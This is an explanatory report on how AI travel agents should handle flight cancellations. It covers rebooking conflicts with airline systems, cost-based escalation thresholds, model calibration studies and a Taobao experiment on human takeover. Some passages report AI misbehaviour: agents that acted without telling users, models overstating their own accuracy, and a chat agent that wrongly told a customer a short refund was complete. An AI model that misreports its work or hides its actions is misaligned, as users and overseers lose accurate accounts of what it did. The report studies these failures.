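According to Elliott, American Airlines says the technology has cut its customers' average delay in reaching their final destinations by 25% since 2023. In its own published figures for 2023, the airline reported a 21% reduction in "delay-to-destination hours" from a new reaccommodation tool, and a 19% rise in the number of customers who flew the option they were given. The airline did not name the tool, but AURA came into service that year.

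Those are large improvements if the comparison is fair. But American gave no baseline or method for either figure, and a change since 2023 could be partly due to better weather, HEAT or other new tools. The figures also don't refute the complaints, because an average can improve while some people do much worse. Suppose AURA moves 100 passengers to a flight seven hours later, and 95 of them would have missed the connection anyway. The other five lose seven hours each, or 35 in total. If the 100 freed seats save other travellers two hours each, the airline's total delay still falls by 165 hours.

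We don't know what share of the passengers AURA moved would have made their original flight. American could estimate it from its own records by checking how many of them landed with enough time to reach the original gate. Gate staff told Travelers United that a 45-minute delay triggered the rebooking, but the group could not confirm this, and some of its readers had lost seats after shorter delays.

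A gentler design would give the passenger a seat on the later flight and keep her original seat until boarding closes. One commenter on View from the Wing's *Run to Your Gate, Lose Your Seat*, who said he had 30 years in the business, recalled that staff used to do this and correct the record afterwards. According to American Airlines' *Reservations and tickets*, passengers who stand by for an earlier flight similarly stay on their original flight until the airline confirms them on the new one. The drawback is that one passenger holds two seats, which could keep someone else off the later flight when seats are scarce. The airline therefore has to weigh her chance of making the connection against the other person's need for the seat.

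### Holding the plane instead

American's other tool, Connect Assist, finds connecting flights that the airline could hold briefly for late passengers. Staff used to look for these cases by hand. American Airlines' *Technology is making travel even easier this summer* (2025) describes a test at Dallas-Fort Worth and Charlotte, and its *Travel reinvented* (2025) shows that the airline was using the tool at six hubs by October. The software recommends a hold, and staff check whether it would disrupt later flights or other passengers' trips. According to Afar's *American Airlines Has Started Holding Some Tight Flight Connections for Customers*, the average hold is 10 minutes, and passengers get a text saying how long the plane will wait.

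AURA and Connect Assist need to work from the same forecast, because holding a flight doesn't help a passenger who has already lost her seat on it. If AURA rebooks her at 4:00 and Connect Assist would have held her original flight at 4:20, the airline has made her late for no reason. An outside agent can't predict either decision, so it should pass on the text about the hold at once and not book an alternative in the meantime.

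### When the airline and the traveller's agent both rebook

On the evening of Ruth's cancellation, the airline's software and her own assistant may both try to help within minutes of each other:

- 6:00 p.m. The airline cancels the flight to Lisbon. Its software takes a list of the passengers and starts searching for seats.
- 6:02 p.m. The assistant reads the notice, finds no new flight in her booking and chooses a late flight through New York.
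- 6:04 p.m. The assistant books it.
- 6:05 p.m. The airline's software, still working from its six o'clock list, puts Ruth on the morning flight.

If the assistant changed Ruth's existing booking, she may now have two sets of flights and a ticket that matches only one of them. The airline's check for duplicates may then cancel the set she planned to take. If the assistant bought a separate ticket, the problem appears later, when Ruth flies through New York and misses the morning flight still on her original ticket. The airline records her as a no-show and, under the usual rules, cancels the remaining flights on that ticket, including her flight home.

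Something similar can happen without an AI assistant. A commenter at View from the Wing described arriving in London two hours late from Chicago on American, with a British Airways connection to Belfast. The Belfast flight was four hours late, so the passenger caught it with a paper boarding pass. American, apparently unaware of this, had meanwhile rebooked the passenger to Dublin and recorded a no-show there. Four days later the return flights were gone, and the passenger's father spent more than four hours on the phone getting them back. This too is one unverified comment, but it is plausible because airlines routinely cancel later flights after a no-show.

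A growing number of systems and people can change a booking. In a disruption, American's app may let passengers rebook themselves or show that the airline is already working on an alternative, according to American Airlines' *Turning disruptions into decisions* (2026). The airline has also tested a rebooking chat assistant. A traveller's AI agent may therefore be the seventh party involved in changing one booking, alongside the app, the chat assistant, AURA, the gate staff, the phone line and an online agency.

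Travellers still have good reasons to act for themselves. After a nationwide ground stop in November 2026, Amy Casson of San Diego could not rebook her cancelled flights, so she drove 13 hours to Nashville and bought another ticket home, according to *Carmel Valley woman describes ‘chaos’ getting home after nationwide ground stop* (Chen, 2026). An assistant that always waited for the airline would have left her stranded for longer. Unlike Ruth, though, Casson was already on her way home and had no return flight to lose.

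To avoid conflicting with the airline's rebooking, the assistant should read the booking immediately before changing it and again a few minutes afterwards. If the airline has already put Ruth on a flight that her disruption mandate allows, the assistant should leave the booking alone. If it hasn't, changing the existing ticket is safer than buying a new one. If only a new ticket will get her there, then before the unused flight departs, Ruth needs the airline to remove it from her booking and confirm in writing that her return is intact. If the assistant finds that the airline has overwritten its change, it should stop and ask for help, because changing the booking back could release a seat that neither system can recover.

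### Southwest, December 2022

Rebooking depends on the airline knowing where its crews are and having staff who can step in. Both conditions failed at Southwest Airlines over Christmas 2022. A severe winter storm hit much of the United States from 21 December. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest kept cancelling thousands of flights a day after the weather had improved. In its December 2023 settlement with the airline, the US Department of Transportation counted 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers.

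Southwest's recovery failed at the second step, reassigning crews. Its executives later explained that its crew software was built to solve problems with upcoming flights, and that cancellations came in faster than it could process them. By the time it had a solution, the flights had often already left or been canceled. Schedulers fell back on matching crews to planes by hand, and could not do so reliably even when both were in the same city. Crew members had to phone in to report where they were, many waited for hours, and each new cancellation could undo work the schedulers had just finished.

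Passengers could not solve the problem by contacting staff. The Department found that Southwest's call centre failed hundreds of thousands of customers, some of whom got only a busy signal, and that more than a million people did not get prompt notice about their flights. Staff who did answer could offer little because the airline could not say which of its own flights would operate. Southwest also had no agreements for transferring passengers' tickets to the other big US airlines. Many people rented cars or bought seats elsewhere and claimed the money back later.

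Southwest eventually stopped trying to repair the schedule as it went. It flew about a third of its flights for several days while it moved crews and planes back into position, and returned to nearly normal operations on 30 December. An AI assistant that kept requesting new Southwest flights that week would have had one after another cancelled. It should have noticed that the replacement flights were being cancelled too and told the traveller early that she probably needed another way home.

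## Deciding when to escalate

Ruth's assistant should stop and ask for help if it finds that the airline has overwritten its change. Most of its decisions are less clear-cut. It may be fairly sure that it has picked the right flight or read "next Friday" correctly, and it needs a rule for when that is sure enough to act alone. Escalating means bringing in a person, either Ruth, who knows what she wants, or a member of staff, who can see and change things the agent can't.

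### The threshold formula

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule from two costs. If the agent escalates, somebody spends time on the case, and that time costs the same whether or not the agent had the right answer. If the agent acts alone, it costs nothing when the agent is right and the full price of the error when it is wrong. Call the chance that the agent is right *p*. Acting alone then costs, on average, (1 − *p*) × the cost of an error. Escalating is cheaper when its cost is below that figure, which rearranges to:

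escalate if *p* < 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automated grading, credits the idea to papers from 1970 and 2001.

Suppose the assistant is about to buy Ruth a non-refundable $600 ticket, which would be worthless to her if it chose the wrong flight. A support worker could check the choice in 20 minutes, at a cost of $12. The check costs 2% of the possible loss, so the assistant should buy without asking only if it is more than 98% sure. If it is 95% sure, it should still ask, because acting alone would cost $30 on average, compared with $12 for the check.

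The formula assumes that the agent's confidence is calibrated, so that when it reports 90%, it is right nine times out of ten. It also assumes that someone knows both costs. The labour cost is easy to find. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, multiplied reviewers' time by their hourly rate. The cost of an error is harder to estimate, because the wrong flight could waste a $600 fare or make Ruth miss a wedding.

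The last assumption is that the person gets it right. This holds by definition in the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, which count the recorded human decision as the correct answer. A clerk at Boston airport on a bad night is less reliable. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a formula for a helper who can also be wrong, replacing the 1 with the helper's accuracy. If support staff get 95% of such cases right, the threshold for Ruth's ticket falls from 0.98 to 0.93. Shaikh's helper is a stronger AI model, but the arithmetic is the same for a person.

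When the person is Ruth, the agent also has to decide whether a question is worth her time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a model estimate how much each possible answer would improve its choice, and ask only if the expected gain exceeded the burden of interrupting the user. A question has no value if every answer leads to the same booking, such as "window or aisle?" when only middle seats are left. One test was to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, based on five earlier choices. Across all their tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included a fixed confidence threshold, which needed new tuning for each task, as the formula predicts, because the right threshold depends on the stakes.

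### Act reversibly, then ask

On the night of the cancellation, asking costs more than the support worker's time, because other stranded passengers are taking seats while Ruth waits for an answer. If there is a 20% chance that she loses a seat worth $150 to her, waiting adds $30 on average. That brings the cost of escalating to $42 and lowers the confidence the assistant needs to act without asking to 0.93. Since the assistant is 95% sure, it should take the seat tonight, although it should have asked on a quiet afternoon.

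A long queue lowers the threshold further. If a longer wait raises the chance of losing the seat to 60%, escalating costs $102 and the threshold falls to 0.83. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy uses a threshold of this kind, which depends on the backlog. They also account for the delay that each added case can cause to others in the queue, which Ruth's case leaves out. Their model assumes that the experts are always right, and they tested it on maths and medical questions rather than on stranded passengers.

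In their model, the system finds out whether its answer was right only when an expert reviews it, so an agent that stops escalating during a storm also stops learning how often it is wrong. Their algorithm corrects for this by assuming the worst about any type of case that experts have rarely reviewed. A travel company will also learn of some errors from customer complaints, but usually after the flight has left.

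Lowering the cost of an error changes the threshold far more than any queue does. If the ticket is refundable, choosing the wrong flight might cost Ruth only $50 in fees and trouble. Escalation still costs $42, so the threshold falls to 0.16. An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore book the refundable seat at once and ask afterwards.

The asking matters, because the $50 assumes that someone notices the mistake while the refund is still available. For an assistant that is 80% sure, the average costs compare as follows:

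| What the assistant does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Buys the non-refundable ticket without asking | 20% × $600 = $120 |
| Asks first, while the seat may go | $12 + $30 = $42 |
| Takes the refundable seat, then asks | $12 + 20% × $50 = $22 |

This works only if the refundable option costs about the same. An $80 premium would wipe out the saving, so a free hold or the airline's own free alternative is better when Ruth can get one. The US 24-hour cancellation rule wouldn't help in Boston, because the replacement flight leaves too soon.

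A refundable booking can also be harder to undo than it sounds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring what an agent changed: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Cancelling a flight usually fails the last two, since only the airline can give the seat back and another passenger may already have it. A refund only compensates Ruth, and until it arrives, the charge may use up the credit she needs for a hotel. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility grades for 536 software tools that agents use, and then one of them reviewed a sample with AI help. Only 75 of the 148 ratings from the review matched the draft, and 67 rated the action as harder to undo than the draft did. A developer should therefore test whether an airline's refund or hold works before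 relying on it.

The developer also cannot count on the agent to ask afterwards. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on requests where more than one item could match. In one version of the test, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Ordinary program code should send Ruth the message, with the deadline for undoing the choice, as soon as the assistant reserves a seat.

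### Who bears the loss changes the threshold

The $600 in the first example is the total loss, no matter who bears it. A company that sets the threshold in its own interest would count only its share. If its terms of service leave it with $60 of the loss and it pays the full $12 for labour, its threshold would be 1 − 12/60, or 0.80, instead of 0.98.

The gap matters whenever the agent's confidence falls between those two figures. At 90%, letting the agent act alone costs the company an average of $6, against $12 for a support worker, so the company saves $6 while Ruth loses an average of $54. If the company's share of the loss from a mistake fell to $12 or less, its threshold would be zero, and it would have no financial reason to pay for a human check, apart from the customers it might lose.

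The same incentive affects which person the agent asks. Asking Ruth costs the company almost nothing and leaves a record of her approval, while asking staff costs $12. A company that considers only its own costs will probably have the agent ask her too many questions and its staff too few. To check for this, a buyer or regulator can ask what two cost figures were used to set the threshold, and whether the error cost is the traveller's loss or only the company's.

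### Eight models, eight thresholds

A model with no instructions about costs still acts in some cases and escalates in others, so it has its own threshold for escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold for eight models, using records of human decisions. In one dataset of 119,390 hotel bookings, the models had to predict whether each guest would keep or cancel the booking. The other datasets covered loan approvals, toxic comments on Wikipedia and film preferences, and a side test used moral dilemmas.

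Each model saw a case and a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. It made a prediction, then chose whether to go ahead or pass the case to a human. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | mini 53%, nano 91% |
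| Qwen3.5 | 9B 56%, 397B 81% |
| Mistral | Small 24B 85%, Mixtral 8x7B over 100% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick 92%, 3.3 70B over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. With a $600 ticket and $12 of labour, GPT-5-mini would act alone far too often, while Llama 3.3 would send staff many cases they didn't need to see. Model size didn't predict the difference, since the larger model acted alone more readily in one family and less readily in another. None of the eight is a current leading model, and predicting a cancellation is simpler than rebooking a trip, so the exact figures won't transfer. The spread between models is the more useful finding, because replacing the model inside a travel agent can change how often it escalates even if nobody edits the instructions.

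The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often it escalated with and without the hint. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), the model overestimated its accuracy. Averages could hide errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

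They then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the right confidence threshold for answering 75%. The smaller Qwen model barely changed, going from 62% correct decisions to 64%. Letting it reason at length without this information didn't help either, but the two together brought it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the information alone and to 87% with more reasoning as well.

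Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked best. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on answers that set out the cost calculation step by step. It then made almost perfect decisions, even on the film data, which it had not trained on, but it still had the hint about how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct at the four-to-one cost ratio. Training can teach a model the arithmetic, but the model still needs a trustworthy *p*, and an AI travel agent choosing a flight gets no such hint.

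### Can the agent's confidence supply *p*?

Models' stated confidence is generally too high to use without adjustment. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to judge whether their own finished programming work was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence averaged 73%, but it succeeded 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence averaged 77%, but it succeeded 22% of the time. Newer models are not reliably better. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models questions about a folder of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time.

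That gap would be expensive on Ruth's $600 ticket. A stated confidence of 98% meets the 0.98 threshold, so the assistant would buy without asking. If it were really right 82% of the time, the average loss would be $108, and a $12 check would avoid most of that. Sánchez's scoring sometimes marked correct answers wrong, so the true gap may be smaller, but buying without asking would make sense only if the gap were very small.

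Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better in the same study. When its stated confidence was 90% or more, that confidence averaged about 94% and it was right 95% of the time, or 89% when the folder also held irrelevant documents. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on this different task. Calibration seems to depend heavily on the task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that check text for made-up claims, and found that the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model only 15%. Two GPT-6 models in that study were overconfident by 16 and 18 points. A developer therefore has to measure calibration on travel bookings, and probably separately for purchases, changes and refunds.

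An inflated confidence score can still separate easy cases from hard ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on 87 unsolved maths problems. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved 10%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Maths is very different from travel, but a booking assistant's score should also be used to rank cases, with the probability of being right taken from past cases with similar scores. If the assistant was right in 91% of the bookings where it said 99%, then *p* is 0.91.

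Checking a high confidence threshold takes a lot of past bookings. To be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 2%, a company needs about 150 cases in a row without a mistake. Until it has them, the agent should escalate expensive, irreversible purchases whatever its confidence score.

How the developer asks for the estimate also matters. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling the model to look for faults, instead of asking whether the work was correct, cut confident predictions on failed tasks from 72% to 45%. For a flight, that would mean a separate check with an instruction such as "find a reason this itinerary is wrong for this traveller". For one of their three models, though, looking for faults lowered the scores of good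 and bad work alike, and correcting its ordinary estimates against real outcomes worked better.

Training can make an agent's confidence score more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for estimates that matched the final result of each task. In a simulated household, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent became good at telling from the start which tasks it would fail, but was weaker at noticing when an attempt was going wrong. Such training could help a booking agent send complicated requests to staff before it acts on the booking.

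Better estimates of an agent's chance of success would probably improve escalation decisions more than a cleverer rule would. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of paid programming jobs with a penalty for failure. The models accepted or declined jobs roughly rationally given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so many models took jobs they should have refused.

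A second model can check doubtful cases before they reach staff, which helps when the queue is long. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a cheap model passed the 23% of grading decisions where its confidence was lowest to GPT-6, and the pair matched GPT-6's accuracy at a third of the cost. But the second model may make the same mistake as the first, so agreement between two models on a flight is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent clerks. Sánchez found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, though how strongly depended on the scoring.

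### Cases that should always go to a person

Some cases should reach a person whatever the score, because the formula breaks down for them. If a mistake could do $60,000 of harm, the threshold is 0.9998, and a company would need about 15,000 cases without an error to show that its agent meets it. No travel company is likely to have that many comparable cases, and some harms have no sensible price. Five triggers cover most of this ground:

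- The traveller asks for a person. The score estimates whether the agent will get the answer right, and she may want a person for a reason the agent doesn't know. An angry tone without such a request is a weaker signal.
- A child is stranded. Someone has to know which adult is with the child tonight and who will meet the new flight. A seat on the next departure could be a perfectly good rebooking for an adult and leave a twelve-year-old alone at an airport at midnight.
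- The traveller has a medical or disability need. A replacement flight may use a smaller aircraft whose hold cannot take her powered wheelchair, or arrive after her medication runs out. The list of available flights won't show either problem.
- There is a visa or passport problem. A new route may pass through a country where she needs a visa just to change planes. She may find out only at the gate, when the airline refuses to board her and the original seat has gone.
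- The records conflict. If the booking record shows the morning flight and the ticket still shows the cancelled one, the agent may give a confident answer based on the wrong record. Someone with access to both has to correct them.

The agent can still protect the traveller's position while it waits, for example by holding another seat, as long as this doesn't release the one she has.

Program code should apply these triggers, so that they take effect even when the model is confident. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in commercial use that works this way. The language model chooses whether to answer, ask a question or hand the case over, while code limits how many questions it may ask and enforces the rules for handing over. In that system, one request for a human doesn't guarantee a transfer, because the rules also depend on the state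 of the conversation. That may be reasonable for routine account questions, but a stranded traveller shouldn't have to ask twice. The travel-agency policy in the benchmark *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) is even stricter and allows a transfer only if the agent can't handle the request.

Code can detect some triggers without a language model. Airlines mark unaccompanied children and wheelchair requests in the booking record with standard codes, and software can compare the flights on the ticket with those in the booking. The software has to rely on the model to spot a need that the traveller mentions only in passing, such as "I have to be home for dialysis on Thursday". The model should err towards escalating in these cases, because a false alarm costs $12 and a missed need could put the traveller in hospital.

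## Handing the case to a person

When Ruth's assistant escalates a problem, it has to find someone who can fix it and who agrees to take it on. The message "connecting you to an agent", followed by an hour in a queue, does neither. In a proper handover, another person receives the case, its record and the power to act. Companies can easily overlook the power to act, because a helpful employee without access to the ticket looks much like one with access.

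### Six steps from the agent to a person

The agent first chooses who should get the case, which depends on what is stuck.

| What is stuck | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A choice or a consent | Ruth | Only she knows whether a late arrival is worse than an extra stop |
| The agent's own error, or a tool that has stopped working | The provider's staff | They can read the agent's logs and phone the other companies |
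| A change well before travel, or a refund of money the agency charged | The online agency | It normally controls the ticket, or was the merchant of record |
| A cancelled or missed flight on the day | The airline | It has the seats and usually controls the ticket by then |

United's contract bars AI agents from servicing its tickets, so a United case has to go back to the traveller. Other airlines will often want to speak to the passenger too. Handing a case to an airline may therefore mean giving Ruth the right phone number and a few lines to read out, unless the provider has staff who will wait on hold for her.

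Handing a case to the wrong party can waste days. Skift's *Who Owns the Customer When OTA Clients Try to Rebook a Flight* describes Ash, a management consultant whose Etihad flight from Mumbai to Boston was disrupted by the Middle East airspace closures in March 2026. Etihad told him to speak to his travel agent. By his account, Expedia, where he had top-tier loyalty status, replied that the ticket was non-refundable and that he should deal with the airline. An Expedia supervisor eventually rebooked him, but by the next morning the booking had disappeared from the Expedia app.

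The agent then freezes its work in progress, including queued retries, scheduled payments and its permission to accept alternative flights. Otherwise a clerk might rebook Ruth at 9:20 and a retry queued at 9:10 might undo the change at 9:22. Program code should enforce the freeze, as it does the spending limits. The agent can keep reading the booking, but it should leave any held seat alone and tell the clerk when the hold expires.

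Next the agent sends the record, which should be short enough to read in half a minute. The recipient has to explicitly accept the case and confirm that they can act on it, so the agent should ask "Can you reissue this ticket now?" rather than "Can you help?" If nobody accepts within, say, five minutes, the agent should try another recipient. Ruth can wait in the airport queue while the provider's staff wait on the phone, as long as only one of them makes the change.

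The agent tells Ruth who has her case, how to reach them, when to expect an answer and what to avoid doing in the meantime, such as buying another ticket. It also tells her if nobody has accepted the case yet, because she may do better by walking to the desk.

Before closing the case, somebody has to check that the booking record and the ticket show the same new flight and that the return is intact. They have to check both again the next morning, which would have caught the problem with Ash's booking. Only then should the agent get its permissions back, with limits that fit the new trip.

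### A record for a missed connection

Suppose Ruth's flight from Denver lands in Boston 70 minutes late and the night flight to Lisbon has already left. Her assistant finds no replacement in the booking and escalates. The record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Move Ruth to the 8:10 a.m. flight to Lisbon on 11 May without charge, and reissue the ticket |
| Urgency | Two seats on sale at 9:12 p.m. |
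| Where she is | Boston airport, travelling alone, reachable by phone |
| What happened | Landed 9:05 p.m. on 10 May. The Lisbon flight left at 8:50 p.m. Both flights are on one ticket |
| Who controls what | An online agency sold the ticket. The airline appears to control it now |
| Current state | The booking and the ticket both still show the missed flight. Return on 20 May is intact |
| Tried so far | The airline's change page asked for $310 at 9:10 p.m. The agent did not pay. It has held and cancelled nothing |
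| Her limits | Same cabin, in Lisbon by 8:20 a.m. on 12 May, no new ticket without asking her |
| Unknown | Where her suitcase is |
| Agent | Frozen at 9:14 p.m., still reading the booking |

The request comes first because a clerk with a queue may read no further. The $310 quote shows the clerk that somebody has treated an involuntary change as voluntary, so she doesn't try the same page. The return flight is included because Ruth could lose that too if she is marked as a no-show. "Appears to" marks the one entry the agent has inferred. Everything else should come straight from the systems' responses or from Ruth, with the full conversation attached in case the clerk doubts a line.

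The record leaves out her passport and card numbers because the clerk doesn't need them to put her on the morning flight and because the record may pass through several companies.

### The Taobao experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measurement of what happens to customers when a person takes over from an AI agent. It reports a customer service experiment on Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 and covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to keep handling every chat themselves. The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the first two weeks of August, when nobody had the agent.

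The agent took only standard problems, which made up 39,432 chats, or 5.8% of the total. Workers handled the rest from start to finish, as before. They also supervised the agent's chats and could step in at any time. Two monitoring programs could also pass them a chat, one by looking for frustration and the other by looking for requests beyond the agent's abilities.

| Chats | Duration | Contacted again within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
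|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% shorter | No clear change | No clear change |
| Standard problems | 15% shorter | Up 2.3 points, within the range of chance | Down 0.41 |
| Other problems | 2% shorter | No clear change | Up 0.09 |

Duration fell by 15% for standard problems. The paper gives the fall as 16.8%, which is the unconverted coefficient from a logarithmic scale. Its finding that the agent didn't increase repeat contacts is a little less certain than it sounds, because analysing the same data by the hour instead of by the day showed a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points on standard problems. Repeat contacts were common anyway, at 43% of all chats. Only 17% of chats received a rating.

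The higher ratings on other problems came from chats the AI never touched. Workers with an agent switched away from those chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one. A travel company might therefore benefit from letting the people who take over from its agent also handle ordinary cases. Wang and colleagues see a drawback, since dedicated supervisors would probably notice a failing chat sooner. But those supervisors would spend their days with annoyed customers and might lose touch with ordinary work.

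To compare different kinds of takeover, the researchers matched 11,069 chats started by the AI to similar chats that workers in the other group handled alone. They matched on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Contacted again | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program flagged a request beyond the AI (technical) | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No change |
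| Program flagged frustration (emotional) | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, weak evidence | Down 0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

People took over 65% of these chats, even though Alibaba had picked the problems as suitable for AI. In the technical cases, they fully made up for the AI's limits, but the chats were longer. The last row is odd because customers whom the AI served from start to finish came back no more often than the others, yet rated the service almost as badly as those who had lost their temper. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way the AI communicated, which is plausible, though some customers may have given up.

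### Why the late takeovers went badly

The program that looked for frustration tended to call in a worker late in the chat, often after the customer had been through several useless exchanges. Technical escalations and those that workers started came much earlier, while customers were still only mildly annoyed.

In one example chat from the paper, a customer had paid 653 and got back 598. The AI apologised, then said the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it. A worker took over, checked the order number with the customer, found a service fee that the refund had left out, and arranged to pay back the rest.

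Workers also did less for customers who were already angry. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and replied about a second more slowly. A language model graded the transcripts and judged that workers took the initiative in 44% of the emotional cases and 58% of the technical ones. It also gave them lower marks for their solutions in the emotional cases, but about the same marks for empathy. The researchers suggest the cause is learned helplessness, meaning that workers stop trying when they think they can't win a customer back.

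That explanation may be right, but these differences are small compared with a 50% longer chat and a rating nearly a full point lower. Selection probably accounts for part of the gap. Everyone in the emotional group lost patience during the chat, while the customers they were matched with only started out in a similar mood, and many of those presumably stayed calm. Customers who get angry halfway through would probably give lower ratings whoever had answered them. Pay may also matter, since workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, whereas the paper describes pay by volume alone for the standard problems.

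Random assignment supports the overall results, but the comparison by type is much weaker evidence. That comparison fits the advice to take over early, but it doesn't show how much an earlier takeover would help. A company could find out by lowering the threshold for takeover in a random half of its chats.

### From a refund to a cancelled flight

The 2024 system is old by the standards of AI agents, and today's models would surely finish more of those chats alone. They also talk to customers differently, so the drop in ratings may not apply to them. But rebooking travel is harder than most of the work Alibaba gave its agent, much of which concerned payments.

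A bigger difference is that nothing ran out while a Taobao customer waited. The average chat lasted under eight minutes, and the worker who took over could usually settle the matter within the company. If a takeover in Boston makes the conversation 21% longer, Ruth may lose the seat during the extra minutes. Technical takeovers preserved quality at Taobao, but that is weak evidence about whether she would get to Lisbon. A travel company should therefore track whether travelers reach their destinations as well as how they rate the service.

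The finding about timing probably carries over, but the trigger for handing over has to be different. Passengers on a cancelled flight are already upset when they start typing, so a program that looks for frustration would flag most of them immediately. Facts make better triggers, such as a second failed attempt at the same change, a traveller who has had to repeat herself, or a flight with only a few seats left.

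Wang and colleagues also summarise earlier field studies, which suggest that a bad start makes customers harder to serve. L. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, found that a voice system reduced complaints in some cases, but when it failed to understand callers, more of them needed a person and their results were worse. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging customers with AI in online chats*, found that AI help made replies faster and lifted customers' mood in some chats, but did poorly when the customer was coming back after an earlier failure. A traveller sent from the airline to the agency and back again is in that position. Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2021) found that negative emotion adds to the work of serving a customer and tends to build on itself.

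Software may be good at sending people to the right desk the first time. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that asks customers about a suspicious payment and decides whether it is fraud, a scam or a dispute. In tests on about 3,000 simulated customers based on real phone transcripts, the best model improved classification accuracy by 30.6% over the bank's old phone menu. More than 90% of the handovers the agent made were appropriate, and it caught more than 90% of the cases that needed one. However, simulated customers don't hang up as real ones might, and the bank's figures don't cover what happened after the transfer.

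The same study gives a reason not to have a model do all the monitoring of handovers. GPT-4.1 graded the conversations and agreed with the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. Random guessing on a yes-or-no rating would agree 50% of the time. Newer models may do better, but until a company has checked whether its model does, it should have people read a sample of the conversations that ended in a takeover.

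### Approval without a transfer

The AI could stay in the conversation with Ruth and ask a member of staff to approve its next step, instead of handing her over. Nirmal Mukhi, chief architect of ASAPP, which sells customer-service AI to airlines, argued for this at a Skift conference. Skift's *How Agentic AI Is Solving The Billion-Dollar Hold Queue* summarizes his proposal as sending high-stakes decisions silently to a person while the AI keeps control of the conversation. Ruth would notice a pause and then get an answer, without having to explain anything twice.

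Silent approval saves staff time only under certain conditions. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which AI drafts the work and people check it. The AI relieves the queue only if checking the drafts and repairing the errors that slip through takes less human attention than doing the work by hand. Suppose a clerk needs 20 minutes to rebook a passenger. If checking the AI's proposal takes 4 minutes, and 10% of approvals go wrong and take an hour each to repair, the average is 4 + 6 = 10 minutes and the desk handles twice as many passengers. If a careful check takes 12 minutes and 15% of approvals go wrong, the average is 12 + 9 = 21 minutes, which is longer than rebooking without the AI.

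During a storm, it is tempting to shorten the check, which lowers the first number and raises the second. The reviewer's approval screen, like Ruth's, should show the airline's own data instead of the AI's summary.

Silent approval suits a fully specified action that needs a yes or no from someone with authority, such as releasing a held seat or waiving a fare difference. It works poorly when a fact is missing, because the reviewer can't ask Ruth. It also doesn't satisfy a request to speak to a person, or any legal duty to offer one. Only the airline or the seller can have its agent's actions reviewed by someone with power over the ticket. Staff at Ruth's provider could approve her assistant's request to the airline, but the airline would still have to agree.

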